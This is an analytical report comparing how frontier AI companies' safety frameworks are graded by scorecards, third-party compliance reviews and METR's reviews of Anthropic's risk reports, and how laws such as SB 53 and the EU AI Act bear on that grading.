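Stelling and colleagues scored Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%, while the Future of Life Institute ranked Google DeepMind above Meta. They explain that they scored only explicit commitments in the frameworks, while other assessments also count things like safety research and model cards. Meta made more explicit commitments on modelling threats and monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind lost marks for relying more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

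This accounts for much of the difference in the overall rankings. It is a less convincing explanation for the institute's frameworks grade, because the panel used SaferAI's own indicators there. Both companies revised their frameworks in April 2026, but those revisions can't explain the gap in that grade, because Google DeepMind's lead on frameworks was larger, at C+ to D+, in the Future of Life Institute's previous edition, which came out before them.

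Differences in weighting may explain more. In SaferAI's scores, Meta leads Google DeepMind under three headings but trails by seven points on risk treatment, which covers security and safeguards. Someone who accepted all of SaferAI's scores but counted risk treatment for 40% of the total and the other headings for 20% each would put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta, by 21.8% to 21.0%. The institute's experts could choose their own weights. They praised Google DeepMind for linking its capability thresholds to security levels from the research organisation RAND, and thought Meta's treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate.

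A one-point gap that depends on the weights means little. Stelling and colleagues also report a third scorecard, AI Lab Watch, which gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. It substantially disagrees with the other two, but it grades the companies' safety work in general, so it doesn't show which framework is better.

### Have grades led to a race to the top?

Companies have had public scorecards to respond to since 2023, and SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024. If grades were producing a race to the top, the frameworks should have become stronger since then, especially in the areas graders criticized.

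All four of the highest-ranked companies in the 2026 index have retreated from pledges to pause, the commitments that would cost them most. Stelling and colleagues found smaller retreats too. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". It also removed a benchmark that counted AI doubling the recent pace of AI research as a substantial acceleration. These changes lowered both companies' scores, and neither company explained them in a change log.

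Anthropic's grade fits the theory even less well. Between the two editions of the index, the company gave up its unilateral pause commitment, which one of the Future of Life Institute's experts wrote had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Its frameworks grade nevertheless rose from C+ to B-. The rise may reflect Anthropic's promise to publish risk reports every three to six months and its release of a second framework to comply with new laws. A one-step change may be noise in any case. But with no fixed weights and no individual grades, outsiders can't tell how much the lost commitment counted. A company could reasonably conclude that Anthropic had dropped its most demanding promise without hurting its grade.

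Some evidence points the other way. Meta's new framework names an executive responsible for risk assessment and protects employees who report violations, and its grade went up. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the index's company survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He said more than half the companies had answered it, after showing almost no interest at first. Tegmark is not neutral, and answering a questionnaire is much easier than changing a safety policy. Still, the response rate suggests that some companies care how they look, which a race to the top requires. But xAI did not answer this year, for the first time since the first edition.

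Regulation is a more obvious cause of Meta's improvement than its grades are. California's AI safety law protects employees who report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", and Meta's new framework contains the same phrase. Meta also promises its risk director enough "human, financial, and computational resources", wording almost identical to that in the European Union's code of practice. Such matches are rarely accidental. The Future of Life Institute itself says that companies published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

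The grades may still have helped, perhaps by showing legislators what to require or by giving Meta's staff an argument for doing more than the minimum. But comparing grades before and after can't separate these effects from the law's, and neither scorecard has an ungraded group of similar companies for comparison. The weakened pledges don't prove that grading has failed either, since companies might have weakened them further without it.

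One could at least check whether companies fix the faults that graders publish, and so far the results are mixed. SaferAI found that hardly any company had an executive responsible for risk. Meta has since appointed one, but its framework still describes no internal or external audit. Google DeepMind's revision of April 2026 still doesn't say which body makes the final decision. A better test would be to send detailed feedback to half the companies a year before the rest and compare their next revisions. With a dozen frameworks, though, this test could detect only a large effect.

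Stelling and colleagues also warn that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. A scorecard based only on the framework would count such commitments as progress. Graders would have to see what the company does to find out whether they were.

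## Grading with access inside the company: audits and compliance reviews

Alaga and colleagues' third method, the audit, would let graders see what a company does as well as what it publishes. The company might commission an audit firm, a university or a civil society organisation, or assemble a panel of individual experts. Alaga and colleagues suggest the auditors could use the rubric as their standard, and could also interview key staff, review financial documents, and visit the offices to run or observe safety tests. In exchange, the auditors would probably have to sign non-disclosure agreements.

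Alaga and colleagues expect this access to help most with credibility, feasibility, compliance and empowerment. An auditor could use unpublished test results to judge whether the tests would have caught a dangerous model. The auditor could also check budgets to see whether the safety team has enough money, and interview staff to find out whether the product team interferes with its work. The omission of robustness from the list is surprising, because companies may well not publish their stress tests.

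Audits take much more time than surveys or Delphi studies and may cost more. They also work only if the company cooperates fully and doesn't interfere. Another problem is that the company chooses the auditor. A non-disclosure agreement may also stop the auditor from publishing the evidence behind a grade, so outsiders could find the grade harder to check even though it is better informed.

### Compliance and adequacy

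*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* develops one part of this idea. Of its 14 authors, led by Aidan Homewood of GovAI, only Schuett also co-wrote the rubric, although Garfinkel had commented on it. Their question is narrower than the rubric's. A compliance review checks whether the company is doing what its framework says, while an adequacy review would assess whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risks.

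Suppose a framework requires the company to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. A compliance reviewer would check whether staff ran the tests on the right models at the right time. An adequacy reviewer would ask whether a model that passes the tests is likely to be safe. A company with weak tests could do well in the compliance review but badly in the adequacy review.

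Compliance reviews are mainly relevant to the rubric's adherence category, and adequacy reviews to its effectiveness category, but neither match is exact. A compliance review establishes what a company has done so far, but a grader has to judge whether the company will keep its commitments, including those that no model has triggered yet. The effectiveness criteria assume that the company follows its framework, while an adequacy review also examines how the company follows it. An audit on all seven criteria would have to cover both compliance and adequacy.

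### How a compliance review could work

Homewood and colleagues work through six practical questions and suggest three levels of ambition for each.

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
| What do they see? | High-level material, such as organisation charts and board minutes | Also process documents and staff interviews | Also daily operations, models and technical systems |
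| How do they judge compliance? | Against the framework's own wording | Against a light set of specific controls | Against a detailed set of controls |
| What does the company disclose? | That a review took place | The overall result, with a private summary for key stakeholders | A summary, with private detailed results for key stakeholders |
| What follows a failure? | No delays | Delays to certain actions until a few key areas comply | Delays to certain actions until a wider set of key areas complies |
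| When? | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

No existing kind of firm is ideal for compliance reviews. The Big Four (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) know how to run them and protect secrets, but have little experience of frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well, but had never done a compliance review when Homewood and colleagues wrote. Homewood and colleagues therefore favour combining the two, though they warn that shared responsibility can make it unclear who is accountable for the result.

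Many commitments are also too vague to pass or fail. Homewood and colleagues imagine a company that wants its safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe, to stay accurate after release. The company could turn this goal into controls that a reviewer can easily check, such as naming two people to monitor the safety case and reviewing the threats every quarter. But it could have both controls in place and still rely on an outdated argument, and a company that writes its own controls can choose ones that are easy to meet.

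The scheme is probably weakest in how it handles a bad result. Even at the comprehensive level, the company would decide in advance which actions to delay and which areas count as key, and it could choose to act only on the findings it agrees with. The reviews are voluntary, so Homewood and colleagues presumably can't ask for much more than companies would accept.

They still expect reviews to improve compliance. They cite research in which employees did better work when they expected an audit, and note that staff may tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management. Boards would also get an independent account of whether staff follow the policy.

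A company's rivals could benefit from outside reviews too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to matching its competitors' overall risk reduction for its most capable models, delaying development if necessary. This commitment applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk. Outside reviews could help supply that evidence, but compliance reviews alone wouldn't be enough, since a competitor might be complying with a weak framework.

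The main dangers are leaks, cost and false results. Reviewers might see security systems or trade secrets, and Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies can limit the risk of leaks by tracking which files reviewers open and keeping the most sensitive ones in a secure room. Reviews also take up managers' and lawyers' time, which smaller companies may struggle to afford.

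False results are harder to prevent. A reviewing firm that wants to keep a large client has a reason to be lenient, especially if it also sells the client other services. Employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, or because a bad review could delay a release they expect to profit from. Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous surveys, private interviews and protection for whistleblowers.

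### What access has revealed at Anthropic

METR has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models and explains why it is going ahead with the models. METR's reviews are closer to adequacy reviews than to compliance reviews and didn't use the rubric, but they show how access can change an outsider's judgement.

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on unpublished material and concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. After the next report, in August, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks were low but found it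 plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

The August report had a public and a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in the public version that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic said it was plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2. An expert filling in a survey from public documents would not have known how close to 2 Anthropic thought the figure was.

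The terms of access also matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any of it, although it made no redactions. METR had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. A strict grader might also ask how independent METR is, since it helped Anthropic write its first framework.

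### An illustration: external scrutiny at Anthropic

The following example uses the rubric's external scrutiny criterion and version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026. It does not include a grade.

| Indicator | What the text settles | What only an insider could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report that covers "highly capable" models and has significant redactions | Whether Anthropic is right about which models and redactions meet those definitions |
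| Implementation audits | About once a year, Anthropic will commission a third party to review whether it kept its main procedural commitments | What the reviewer saw, and whether staff followed the procedures in practice |

Anthropic's terms for expert review require reviewers to have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the company. Reviewers receive the risk report with only legally necessary redactions and may publish anything except confidential information. These terms are better than those Jurkovic and colleagues had, so a grader shouldn't assume that every outside review of Anthropic meets them.

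But the obligation is narrow. Anthropic says only that it will "work toward" regular external review, while graders using the rubric look for explicit commitments. Anthropic itself decides whether a model is "highly capable", meaning it has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. One safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from the board. According to Anthropic's history of the policy (2026), the trust gained the power in April 2026 to request an external review and approve the reviewers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the trust had not requested a review for the August report.

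The reviews also cover the risk reports, whereas Alaga and colleagues want experts to review the framework itself when a company drafts or updates it. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Under the July text, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them after consulting the trust, with no requirement to ask outside experts. A reviewer may find a weakness in the policy while examining a report, but whether that counts depends on how strict the grader is.

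Anthropic's promise of an annual third-party review fits the implementation audits indicator much better, and G42 has made a similar commitment. But Anthropic's policy settles only one of Homewood and colleagues' six questions, the timing. It says that the review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", without specifying who should carry it out, what they will see, whether anyone will publish the findings or what should happen after a failure.

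A reviewer with access inside the company could check many of its commitments. For example, Anthropic promises to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees and to update the board every quarter on reports of noncompliance. A reviewer could use distribution lists and board minutes to check whether it had done both.

An internal review from October 2024 shows what compliance reviews can miss. Anthropic found that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that this would avoid rushed work. Anthropic may have been right about the science, but a compliance reviewer could only report that the same delay would comply with the new rule, while a reviewer assessing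 adequacy could ask whether six months was too long.

### What the law asks for

GovAI describes companies' frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explain that SB 53 relies on companies to design and carry out their own risk management and to disclose the evidence behind it, because they have much of the expertise. The law also empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims about the risks and about how well their practices work. In the rubric's terms, this covers effectiveness as well as adherence. But the power to check claims doesn't guarantee that anyone will judge every framework, and Singer and colleagues say that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. They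 add that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

According to Homewood and colleagues, the third draft of the European Union's Code of Practice recommended that companies assess whether they would adhere to their own frameworks. This would give companies a larger part in checking their own compliance.

Reviewers also need to know which document they are reviewing. Anthropic handles the requirements of California's SB 53 in compliance frameworks separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a third party could confirm that the company had followed the policy without establishing that it had obeyed the law.

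Under an executive order from June 2026, federal national security agencies instead assess the cyber capabilities of AI models against a classified benchmark. These assessments reveal little about the quality of a company's framework. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It recommends using federally funded research centres as independent assessors. The same concern would apply if a government graded frameworks against criteria it had written.

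Alaga and colleagues think that governments should ultimately decide whether frameworks are adequate, with input from academia and civil society. Anthropic partly agrees, and recommends in its policy that third parties eventually judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough, possibly through national regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legislation that would include auditing and embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's. But under the July policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the "ultimate determination" about whether a risk assessment is adequate.
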